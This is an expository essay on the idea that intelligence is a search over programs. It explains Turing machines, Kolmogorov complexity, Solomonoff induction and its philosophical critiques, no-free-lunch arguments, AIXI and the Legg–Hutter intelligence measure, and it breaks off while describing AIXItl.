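# Is intelligence a search over programs, and how hard would that search be?

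## What it means to call intelligence a search over programs

Program search means looking through possible computer programs for one that passes a test or scores well. Several writers on artificial intelligence hold that learning and thinking are fundamentally searches of this kind. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who wrote early about the gains from making neural networks larger, stated this view bluntly in August 2024. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what a grand theory of intelligence would look like, Branwen replied in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that "all intelligence is, is search over Turing machines".

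A Turing machine is an idealised computer, so the claim is about programs. On this view, a child who learns and a company that trains a bigger neural network both try more and longer programs and apply the ones that work to the case at hand. Branwen says there is "no general master algorithm" and no "special intelligence fluid", only a huge number of special cases that brains learn and store. In a later introduction to the transcript, Branwen reworded the claim as search "over many small programs", which is slightly at odds with the "more and longer" machines of the interview.

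### Machines, programs and lists

Alan Turing described his machines in 1936, while studying which mathematical questions a mechanical procedure can settle. In the standard account, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the machine has a tape of squares that each hold one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table of rules determines everything the machine does. Each rule covers one combination of state and scanned symbol and specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

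One small machine has two states. In state 1 it writes a 0, moves one square to the right and switches to state 2. In state 2 it writes a 1, moves one square to the right and switches back to state 1. On a blank tape it prints 010101... forever.

The definition doesn't limit the length of the tape or the time a machine may take, so no function counts as uncomputable merely because a computer ran out of memory. Some functions therefore count as computable even though they would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for any computable problem some Turing machine computes the answer. If the thesis is right, a search over all Turing machines covers every method of computation.

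Turing then showed how to build one machine that can simulate any other. He did this by turning rule tables into text. State number *i* becomes a D followed by *i* copies of A, symbol number *j* becomes a D followed by *j* copies of C, and R stands for a move to the right. The rule "in state 1, reading symbol 0, write symbol 0, move right, go to state 2" becomes DADDRDAA. Replacing the letters with digits gives 31335311, and joining all the rules gives each machine its own number. The universal Turing machine keeps such a description on one part of its tape and a running record of the described machine's tape and state on another. It finds the rule that matches the latest record, writes the next record, and repeats.

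A program is a finite string of bits that one fixed universal machine can run. There are 2^n strings of length n, so each extra bit doubles the number. Listing the strings shortest first, and numerically within each length, gives 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Every program has a definite place on this list, but a search that tries the strings in order can take too long to reach it. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 bits, which is roughly the information in a dozen typed characters, and a computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 40 billion years to try them all.

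### Programs that never stop

Some programs on the list never finish. The 0101 machine runs forever because its table has no rule for halting. Other programs repeat a cycle or keep moving onto fresh tape. A person can often spot such behaviour by reading the program, but no general method can spot it every time. Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a new program that takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. The new program then does the opposite, looping forever if the checker outputs yes and halting if it outputs no. When the new program is given its own text, the checker's output is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

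This trouble starts with small machines. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) establishes whether each machine with five states and two symbols halts when started on a blank tape. Each machine is defined by a table of ten entries, and each entry can be filled in 21 ways, so there are 16,679,880,978,201 possible tables. A more efficient way of generating them reduced the number to 181,385,789, and a computer-checked proof established whether each of those halts. The slowest machine to halt does so after 47,176,870 steps. One that never halts runs chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters its infinite loop, far more than anyone could simulate. The general methods all failed on thirteen machines, which needed their own proofs.

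Proving whether a larger machine halts can be impossible from a given set of axioms, not just laborious. Blanchard and colleagues cite a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts only if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, nobody can prove this from the ZF axioms alone.

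A search over all programs therefore cannot run each candidate to the end before starting the next, because it would eventually reach a program that never ends and get stuck. It has to divide its time among the candidates or judge them without running them.

### The shortest program for a string

Programs also give a way to measure how much pattern a piece of data contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal machine. Here are two strings of 32 bits:

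01010101010101010101010101010101

01101000111010110010100111000101

The first string is "01" repeated sixteen times. The second looks like the result of 32 coin tosses, and the obvious way to output it is to write it out in full. At this length, the programs for the two strings differ only slightly in length, because even the instruction to repeat takes up space. At a million bits, a program of perhaps a few hundred bits can still print the alternating string, while a program for a million coin tosses will almost certainly need close to a million bits.

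A counting argument shows that few strings can be compressed much. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, and each outputs at most one string, while there are 2^n strings of length n. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits. Most strings have no pattern that a program could use to shorten them much, and a learner can do well only when its data come from the small compressible remainder.

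Changing the universal machine changes the measure by at most a constant. A program written for one machine will run on another if it is preceded by an interpreter, and the interpreter's length does not depend on the string.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If a million-bit program could, a few hundred extra bits would let it go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds two million bits. A program of little more than a million bits would then have printed a string that, by definition, no program of two million bits or fewer can print. Compressing a string gives an upper bound on its complexity, but there is no general way to know that no shorter program exists.

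### The parts of a search

Any program search has four parts: a space of candidate programs, a score for how well each one does, an order in which to try them, and a test for when to stop. For example, in a simple school puzzle, the data are 1, 4, 9, 16, and the task is to find a rule that gives the *n*th number.

Let the space be all expressions made from the letter *n*, the digits 1 to 9 and the signs for plus, minus and times. Let the order be shortest first. The score is the number of terms the rule gets right, and the search stops when a rule gets all four. There are ten expressions of one symbol, none of two, and 300 of three, so a search in this order finds *n* × *n* within its first 310 trials. Some of the candidates it meets look like this:

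| Rule | First four values | Terms right | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 20 |
| *n* + *n* | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 12 |
| *n* × 4 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 1 | 10 |
| *n* × 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 1 | 8 |
| *n* × *n* | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 4 | 0 |

Each part can make the puzzle easier or harder. Adding a sign for squaring to the space would shorten the answer to two symbols. Counting correct terms gives every wrong rule in the table the same score, so the scores can't guide the search. Adding up the errors ranks the wrong rules, and a search could use that ranking to decide what to try next, although a smaller error doesn't guarantee that the right rule is near.

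The order in which the search tries rules determines which one it returns when more than one fits. If the space also allows brackets, it contains *n* × *n* + (*n*−1) × (*n*−2) × (*n*−3) × (*n*−4), which fits 1, 4, 9, 16 as well but gives 49 as the next number, where *n* × *n* gives 25. The search returns *n* × *n* because it tries short expressions first. That preference is a search bias, which is something that makes a search try some programs before others.

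Every trial in the puzzle ends, because each expression yields its four values after a little arithmetic. This makes the puzzle easier in one respect than a search over all programs, where a trial might never end.

### Search by a mind and search for a mind

Calling intelligence a search over programs can mean two things. It can mean that a mind searches when it learns, and that the programs it finds are skills, rules or models of its surroundings. It can also mean that a mind is itself a program found by another search, as when evolution tries out genomes or engineers try out designs and training runs.

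Branwen's remarks about learning fit the first meaning, but the interview also covers the second. In *Gwern*, the version of the interview on Dwarkesh Patel's site, Patel asks why intelligence took so long to evolve if it is so useful and is only search. Branwen answers that, given enough evolution, genes can encode a small program directly, so the animal doesn't have to spend resources on an unreliable search during its lifetime. An animal born knowing how to do something already has the result of a search that it didn't have to do itself.

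The two searches can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. Evolution might need an immense number of trials to find a program that learns well, though the program, once found, learns quickly from a few examples. Conversely, the list-and-test method for the number puzzle is relatively easy to find because it takes only a few lines to write, but it would be hopelessly slow at anything ambitious. Anyone estimating how hard intelligence is has to specify which of the two searches they mean.

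### Earlier versions of the claim

The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing (1948) suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He had both meanings in mind, and described the searches that a brain carries out, the evolutionary search for combinations of genes, with survival as its criterion, and a cultural search that people carry out together. He took evolution's success as some support for the general idea.

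In *Program Search as a Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Łukasz Kaiser (2007) argues that solving a problem means searching for a Turing machine with specified properties. Because intelligence is hard to define mathematically, he starts from what he takes to be its best sign, the ability to develop new methods of solving problems. By the Church–Turing thesis, any such method is a Turing machine. The requirements for a solution can also be stated exactly in first-order logic. For instance, a method for sorting cards must return them in the right order, and one method is better than another if it takes fewer steps.

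Kaiser gives a procedure that does this. It starts with a small length limit, lists every machine and every proof below that limit, and checks whether any proof shows that one of the machines meets the specification. If none does, it raises the limit by one and repeats. Requiring a proof avoids the halting problem, because the procedure only checks proofs, which always finishes, and never runs a machine that might never halt. It will find a machine if one exists that provably meets the specification, and otherwise it will run forever.

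Kaiser concedes that the problem is undecidable and intractable in general. He considers only cases where a provable solution exists, and says that even then the plain procedure would take an enormous time to produce tangible results. Most of the chapter therefore describes a more practical programming language and ways for a user to guide the search. A faster search would still leave a gap in the argument. The Church–Turing thesis implies that some Turing machine can carry out any workable method, but not that people find their methods by searching through Turing machines. Kaiser argues for building an artificial intelligence this way, not that human minds work this way.

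Bill Hibbard, of the SSEC Machine Intelligence Project, went further in undated slides about his 2002 book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*. He calls Solomonoff induction, a method that predicts by a weighted vote of all programs consistent with the data, "an algorithm for intelligence whose only fault is inefficiency", and adds that all theory of artificial intelligence is just ways to do this efficiently. "Inefficiency" understates the problem, because Solomonoff induction would need infinite computing power, according to the entry *solomonoff induction* on the website GreaterWrong. No computer, however fast, could run it exactly.

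Hibbard and Branwen both reduce intelligence to programs and computing power, but they disagree about whether there is a master algorithm. Hibbard thinks there is one, and that everything else is a way of approximating it with less computation. Branwen thinks there is only a growing stock of particular programs and the computing power to find more. But working down a list of programs and testing each one is itself a very short general algorithm. Branwen's denial holds up only if intelligence depends mostly on the programs already found, or on knowledge of where to look next, and little on that short procedure.

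## How the programs are weighted: Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff induction, which Hibbard calls an algorithm for intelligence, predicts by a weighted vote of programs in which shorter programs get more weight. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Ray Solomonoff (1964) proposed deriving the probability of a sequence from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce it. He presented few rigorous results, but later work proved that such a predictor needs very little data.

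### The formula

The machine in this theory reads its program bit by bit from one tape and writes its output bit by bit on another. It can't go back and change what it has written, and its output may continue forever. If x is a string of data, the Solomonoff prior gives it the weight

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The sum skips any string that merely adds bits to the end of a program that already prints x.

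A program's weight halves with each extra bit because the bits are treated as coin tosses. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Solomonoff feeds the machine a random input, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. A given 5-bit program has a 1/32 chance of coming up, and M(x) is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x. Özkural (2011) explains in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* that the weights can't add up to more than one if no program is the beginning of another. A run of tosses can then start with at most one program.

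In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reaches the same weights by padding all programs to equal length. A 5-bit program can be padded to 15 bits in 1,024 ways, all of which print the same output, while a 15-bit program is just one string. Giving every 15-bit string equal weight therefore gives the 5-bit program 1,024 times as much weight as the 15-bit one.

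The method predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. This ratio is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next output is a 1.

Suppose a 5-bit program prints zeros forever, and a 15-bit program prints ten zeros and then ones forever. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/32,768, so the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the 5-bit program. Both programs print ten zeros first, so seeing ten zeros doesn't change the odds. If these were the only two programs, the probability of another zero would be 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. But if the eleventh bit is a 1, the 5-bit program is ruled out and the 15-bit program holds all the weight.

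The full sum also includes programs that switch from zeros to ones at other steps. An easily described step takes fewer bits to specify, so a switch there gets more weight. Hutter shows that after n identical bits, the probability of a change is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number n. A change at step 1,048,576 (2^20) is therefore more probable than a change at a typical step nearby. Hutter admits this looks odd, but the probabilities add up to a finite total over all steps, so they can't be high often.

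Programs can also describe random processes. A program for a biased coin contains the bias and uses the rest of its random input to generate the tosses. Up to a constant factor, the sum over programs equals a weighted sum over all probabilistic hypotheses that programs can describe in this way.

### What the weights guarantee

Log loss is a standard way to score a forecaster. If the forecaster gave probability q to the bit that occurred, the loss is −log2(q) bits. The loss is one bit when q is 1/2, two bits when q is 1/4, and zero when q is 1. The losses over a sequence x add up to −log2 of the probability that the forecaster assigned to x as a whole.

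Now let h be any hypothesis in the mixture, with weight w, and let h(x) be the probability it gives to the data. M(x) is a sum of positive terms, and one of them is w × h(x). A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

M(x) ≥ w × h(x).

Mathematicians call this property domination. Taking −log2 of both sides gives

loss of M ≤ loss of h + (−log2 w).

The Solomonoff predictor therefore never loses more than −log2(w) bits beyond what h loses, however long the data run and whatever they are.

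If a 100-bit program captures a regularity exactly, it has no loss and its weight is 2^(−100), so the Solomonoff predictor loses at most 100 bits in total, however long the sequence. A forecaster who always answered "fifty-fifty" would lose a million bits on a million-bit sequence. The predictor loses more than one bit whenever it gives the actual next bit a probability below one half, so it does this fewer than 100 times. If the 100-bit program instead describes a chance process, Solomonoff's limit on the expected sum of squared errors is about 35. On average, then, fewer than 3,500 forecasts will ever miss the true probability by more than 0.1.

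Trying every 100-bit program would take billions of years, but 100 bits of surprise are enough to learn which one is right. So if a regularity has a short program, the difficulty of learning it must come from the computation rather than a shortage of data.

The guarantee limits the total loss but not when the losses occur. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), the predictor solves the problem only once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the program that generates it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the predictor loses something even on a sequence of zeros, while a machine that always predicts zero loses nothing.

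The limit can also be far too high. Hutter imagines a series of identical pictures, each with a complexity of about a million bits. The limit allows up to a million errors, which is useless because anyone who has seen the picture a couple of times expects to see it again. A sharper bound counts only the bits needed to describe the regularity to someone who has seen the data so far. After the first picture, that number is a small constant.

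Hutter argues that other weights can't do much better if the rule for assigning them is simple. If a 50-bit program computes a rival set of weights, then for any hypothesis, the limit those weights give is at most about 50 bits lower than the limit Solomonoff's weights give.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam required an inductive method to be computable and to eventually pick up every computable pattern. Tom Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter *Solomonoff Induction* gives a short proof that no method can meet both requirements.

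For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. We can build this sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far. If it gives a 1 a probability below one half, the next bit is 1; otherwise, the next bit is 0. A program can carry out every step, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

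A famous rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's makes a good example. After n bits, of which k were ones, the rule gives the next bit a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) of being a 1. Putnam's construction then goes as follows:

| Sequence so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Bit written next |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The sequence 010101... defeats Laplace's rule, though a two-state machine can print it. The rule only counts ones and zeros, so it can't detect the alternation. A more sophisticated predictor would detect it, but the same construction yields another sequence that defeats that predictor. Adding the new sequence to the predictor's hypotheses makes another predictor, which a further sequence defeats.

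The Solomonoff predictor does learn every computable sequence, by the bound above. It follows that no program can compute its predictions.

### Levin's repair and its limit

Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, looked for a weaker kind of computability that would avoid the diagonal argument. A similar approach was already known for ordinary functions. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that always give an answer, as f1, f2, f3 and so on. Then the function g(n) = fn(n) + 1 would be computable and would always give an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. So no program can list them all. But if functions may run forever on some inputs, the contradiction disappears, because fn(n) may have no value to add 1 to. A program can list all the functions in this wider class.

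Levin widened the class of probability distributions in the same way. A machine may print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities that the next bit is a 0 or a 1 may add up to less than one. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semi-measure. Levin also required only that a program approach each value from below, which makes the semi-measure semi-computable. For M(x), a computer can run all programs in turns and add each program's weight to a total as soon as that program has printed x. The total rises toward M(x), but nobody can tell how much weight is still to come.

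A program can list all the semi-computable semi-measures, and their weighted sum is also a semi-computable semi-measure. This sum dominates every other member of the class, whereas no computable distribution dominates all the others.

The forecast that a 1 follows x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and while the estimates of both numbers are still rising, their ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach the forecasts from below. If one could, another program could use it to build a sequence as follows. The program writes ones, and for each length it computes better and better lower estimates of the probability that another 1 follows. At some length an estimate must exceed one half, because "all ones" is a computable sequence and the predictor learns it. The program then writes a 0 and continues with ones until an estimate again exceeds one half, as it eventually must,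 and it repeats this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives a 1 more than even odds before each of its infinitely many 0s, so it never learns the sequence. This contradicts the guarantee that the predictor learns all computable sequences.

The forecasts are computable only in the limit. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and there is no way to tell when they have settled.

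Sterkenburg argues that anyone using such a predictor has to decide when to stop refining a forecast, because forecasts have deadlines. If a program makes that decision, the predictor and the program together form a computable predictor, which by Putnam's argument cannot be universal. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

### Occam's razor and the "gold standard"

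Advocates of the theory see it as a precise form of Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer simple hypotheses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues for this view at length. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity plays any part in justifying the theory. The derivation of the loss bound uses only the fact that every hypothesis has some positive weight. It does not assume or prove that short programs are more likely to be true.

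A theorem also supports the doubt: the same family of priors results whether the machine's input comes from fair coin tosses, biased ones, or many other random sources. With a biased coin, a program's weight no longer depends on its length alone, but the predictor is still guaranteed to learn every computable pattern. The weights determine how quickly it learns each one. The mathematics doesn't settle whether the world contains mostly patterns with short programs.

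Solomonoff called the method a "gold standard" for induction, an ideal that practical systems could approach as their computing power grows. Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor, however bad, counts as an approximation to this ideal under some choice of universal machine and time limit. The objection is sound against anyone who merely labels a system an approximation. It is weaker against someone who names the machine and time limit in advance, because the claim that the system approximates the ideal could then turn out false, but they must still defend their choice of machine.

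### The choice of universal machine

In the two-program example, "all zeros" was 5 bits long and "ten zeros, then ones" was 15. Another universal machine could swap the two codes. On that machine, after ten zeros, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a 1. The philosopher Sven Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls such machines "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. All the emeralds anyone has seen are both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for the next one, and which description is simpler depends on the language.

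The usual answer is the invariance theorem, which says that changing the machine lengthens a program by at most the length of an interpreter. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the bound on the loss for a 100-bit regularity rises from 100 bits to 1,100. The increase matters little over a billion observations, but it leaves no useful guarantee over the first thousand. Hutter accepts that predictions from data shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary. He suggests lengthening the data by putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of it.

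It also matters whether the machines or the data are chosen first. Sterkenburg explains that for two machines fixed in advance, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks towards zero as the data grow. But if the data are fixed first, the machines can be chosen to make the difference arbitrarily large.

Forecasts from different machines converge in the long run. Neth derives this from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. No Solomonoff prior rules out anything that another allows, so the theorem implies that the forecasts of any two such priors merge with probability one as the data grow. For a given pair, the sequences on which the forecasts never merge have probability zero, and none of them is computable. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, an idealised agent that acts on predictions of this kind.

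### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the theory answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by pointing to convergence, and the objection that the prior is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't use both answers at once.

By Putnam's argument, each computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may give zero to different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies to them. In Neth's simplest case, one predictor always gives the next bit a 50% chance of being zero, and another always gives it a 100% chance. Their forecasts never get closer, however many zeros appear. More generally, Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have proved that if one predictor gives positive probability to something that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to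 shared evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement.

A defender might require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same computable sequences before seeing any data, but Solomonoff's theory is attractive because it rules out none. Neth also considers the reply that the approximations are only tools for reporting an agent's true, uncomputable probabilities, but doubts that anyone has such probabilities, because a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only computable ones.

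The argument means that approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, but it doesn't show that two careful ones would make different predictions on ordinary data. The "fifty-fifty" predictor is hardly a serious approximation. Still, the sequences that defeat computable predictors aren't especially exotic, since anyone with a copy of a predictor can produce one by running the copy and writing down the less probable bit at each step.

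### No free lunch

Any predictor we can build therefore favours some patterns over others. The no-free-lunch theorem leads to the same conclusion without relying on computability. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a simple version by counting. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit those m outputs. For any unseen input, each of the k possible outputs occurs in k^(n−m−1) of those functions. If all functions are equally likely, every method of guessing that output is right with probability 1/k.

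In their example, there are 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. A learner finds that the function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does it do to 0? About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible answer. The natural guess is f(x) = x, which takes 0 to 0. But the function

f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19,

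fits just as well and takes 0 to 9.

According to statistical learning theory, a learner should choose from a small class of functions, because with too many to choose from it can fit almost any data by accident. The straight lines in this example form a class of 361 functions that includes f(x) = x. But adding x³ − 4x² to each line gives another class of 361, which includes the rival, so keeping the class small doesn't favour either function.

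Past experience alone can't justify favouring some functions over others. Learning which functions are common is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that are each born with a fixed function and survive a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. If every function is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Some functions must be more common at the start for selection to produce creatures that generalise.

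Hutter explains why Solomonoff's prior can beat chance. It also starts from equal weights, but assigns them to programs. When random programs run on a universal machine, outputs with a pattern turn up far more often than they would if each output bit were a coin toss. This preference does little harm if the world turns out to have no patterns, because the "fifty-fifty" predictor has a short program and is therefore one of the hypotheses in the mixture. On any data, the Solomonoff predictor thus loses at most a constant number of bits more than pure guessing.

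### Induction from what one already knows

To explain why anyone should favour programs that are short on one particular machine, Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with accessibility. They give the universal machine a second input tape that holds all the information an observer already has, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web, and call this information a vantage point. The length of a program then measures how hard its output is to reach from that vantage point. A program that prints *Hamlet* could contain the whole text or a one-line command that downloads it. Similarly, a short program can fetch a programming language and a published forecasting model.

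Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction, given the observer's information, with any rival predictor. If the rival's code were added to that information, Solomonoff induction would, by domination, lose at most a constant more than the rival does. The rival's lead without that addition is therefore at most the number of bits its code would save, plus a constant. Those bits measure the information about the data that the code contains and the observer lacks. A rival that wins by 1,000 bits must contain about 1,000 bits of such information, as it would if someone had copied the answers to a test into it.

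This improves on the older bound, which depended on the rival's length. If a rival's code includes a long string of random bits, the older bound allows it to win by a very large margin. The new bound allows only a very small margin, because random bits carry almost no information about the data.

A second theorem shows that cleverness alone can't produce the missing information. On average, a program of r bits creates at most about r bits of information about the data beyond what the observer has, even if the program can use coin tosses. In the example with 19 inputs, a short program can pick out f(x) = x after seeing only that 4 goes to 4. Nobody could pick out the cubic rival before seeing all three observations, because specifying it takes about as much information as the observations contain.

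This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorem if it is read as a guarantee about how the predictor compares with its rivals. It gives no reason to expect the predictor to be accurate, and Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they can't be sure it will be. If the laws of physics changed tomorrow, their predictor would fail, but so would any other predictor that had no advance knowledge of the change.

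The answer to the complaint about machines is less complete. If the observer's information includes an interpreter for a better language, a short pointer can replace the interpreter's full code, and much of the arbitrary constant disappears. But the pointer is itself a program on some machine, and the theorems still contain a constant that depends on that machine. Ebtekar and colleagues say one can choose a machine that keeps the constant small. The theorems also hold for a gruesome machine with a huge constant, so the reason for avoiding it must come from outside the theorems.

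The objections of Putnam, Sterkenburg and Neth still apply to any learner that someone could build, because the new predictor is as uncomputable as the old one. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that every computable predictor can lose by an unlimited margin to another that takes about the same time to run, and they do not analyze the trade-off between data and computing time. Their theorems show that information is the only thing a learner with unlimited time could lack, but not how much of that learner's advantage remains when the time to find and run programs is limited.

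## From prediction to action: AIXI and universal intelligence

Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that the predictor can't influence. An agent also has to compare futures that depend on what it does. In *The New AI* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues that optimal prediction should make optimal action possible too, because a machine could work out which actions have the highest expected reward and take them. Hutter had described such a machine, called AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

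### Actions, observations and rewards

In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe a game in which two 50-cent coins are tossed each round and the player guesses the number of heads. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward for a correct guess is the two coins. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

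The environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Its output in one cycle can't depend on actions in later cycles. The agent doesn't know which program it faces, so AIXI considers every program that would have produced the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's actions. It gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff's prior does.

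If m is the last cycle the agent cares about, AIXI's action in cycle t is

a(t) = arg max Σ … max Σ [r(t) + … + r(m)] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that would produce one complete history, which consists of everything that has happened and one possible future.
- The square bracket holds the total reward in that future.
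- Each earlier Σ adds up the results for every observation and reward that the environment might send in one cycle.
- Each "max" picks the best action for a later cycle, given what the agent will have seen by then.
- "Arg max" returns the best action for the present cycle.

### Two buttons and two programs

Suppose an agent has two buttons, L and R, and only two programs fit its experience. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, pressing L gives half a point and pressing R gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, L also gives half a point, but R gives a full point. The second program is two bits longer, so it has a quarter of the first's weight, and their probabilities are 80% for the first and 20% for the second.

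With one press left, L is worth 0.5 points and R only 0.2, so AIXI presses L. With ten presses left, pressing L every time earns 5 points. If AIXI tries R first, there is a 20% chance that R gives 1 point per press, and AIXI can then keep pressing it for a total of 10. Otherwise, it earns nothing on the first press, returns to L and earns 4.5 from the remaining nine. The average is 5.6 points, so AIXI tries R.

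AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for curiosity. It experiments when the expected reward from the information exceeds the reward lost by experimenting, which depends on the weights. In this example, if the second program is d bits longer than the first, the test is worthwhile only when more than 2^d presses remain. A difference of 20 bits means the agent needs more than a million presses left before it will try R once.

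### Why acting can take more trials than predicting

The guarantees for prediction don't carry over to action. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action determines every later reward. In one, starting with action 1 gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, and starting with action 0 gives no reward. In the other, the results are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't be sure of doing well, however cleverly it reasons.

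In another of Hutter's examples, the agent has to find the single correct output, like a password. If there are N possible passwords, any method can fail N−1 times before it finds the right one. For a random 100-bit password, that is about 10^30 failures. A Solomonoff predictor loses at most about 100 bits on a sequence generated by a 100-bit program, because it sees the correct bit after every mistake, whereas the password guesser learns only that its guess was wrong. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the agent lacks information. Hutter notes that the difficulty disappears if the agent's observations already contain most of what it needs, as they would if someone had shown it the password.

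### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter looked for features common to many informal definitions of intelligence and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. Every environment has a positive weight, which is larger for simpler environments.

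Legg and Hutter use a few simple agents to show how the measure works. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest patterns. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, excels in one fairly complex environment but fails almost everywhere else, so it scores below an agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation. Looking further ahead also raises the score. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for 16 times the reward it would get for resting in that cycle. An agent that considers only the next reward never chooses to climb.

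Under this measure, designing an intelligent agent looks like a search over programs, because any agent that a computer can run is a program and Υ gives each one a score. AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. Leike and Hutter prove that ordinary programs can come as close to that score as we like. One such program stores AIXI's first k actions in a table, with k large enough that later rewards hardly matter. But nobody knows how to fill in the table, and nobody can compute Υ exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so we have no practical way to find or recognise an excellent program.

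The choice of weights also needs justification. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows that some universal machines give one environment a weight of one half and all the others together almost none. Such a machine reserves the one-bit program "1" for the favoured environment and makes all other working programs very long. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue scores higher than the agent with the table.

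Hibbard also questions the preference for short programs. We may prefer short programs in Solomonoff induction, where they are possible explanations of the data, but here each program is an environment that tests the agent. Longer programs are harder tests, so one could argue that they should count for more. Giving all environments equal weight doesn't work either. Hibbard proves that every agent gets the same score if all environments of a given size count equally and none ever returns to an earlier state.

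### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It limits each program to l bits in length and t steps of running time per cycle. Unlike AIXI, it searches over programs that act as agents. In each cycle, every candidate outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. A candidate could win every comparison by giving huge estimates, so Hutter admits only programs that have a proof that they never overestimate.

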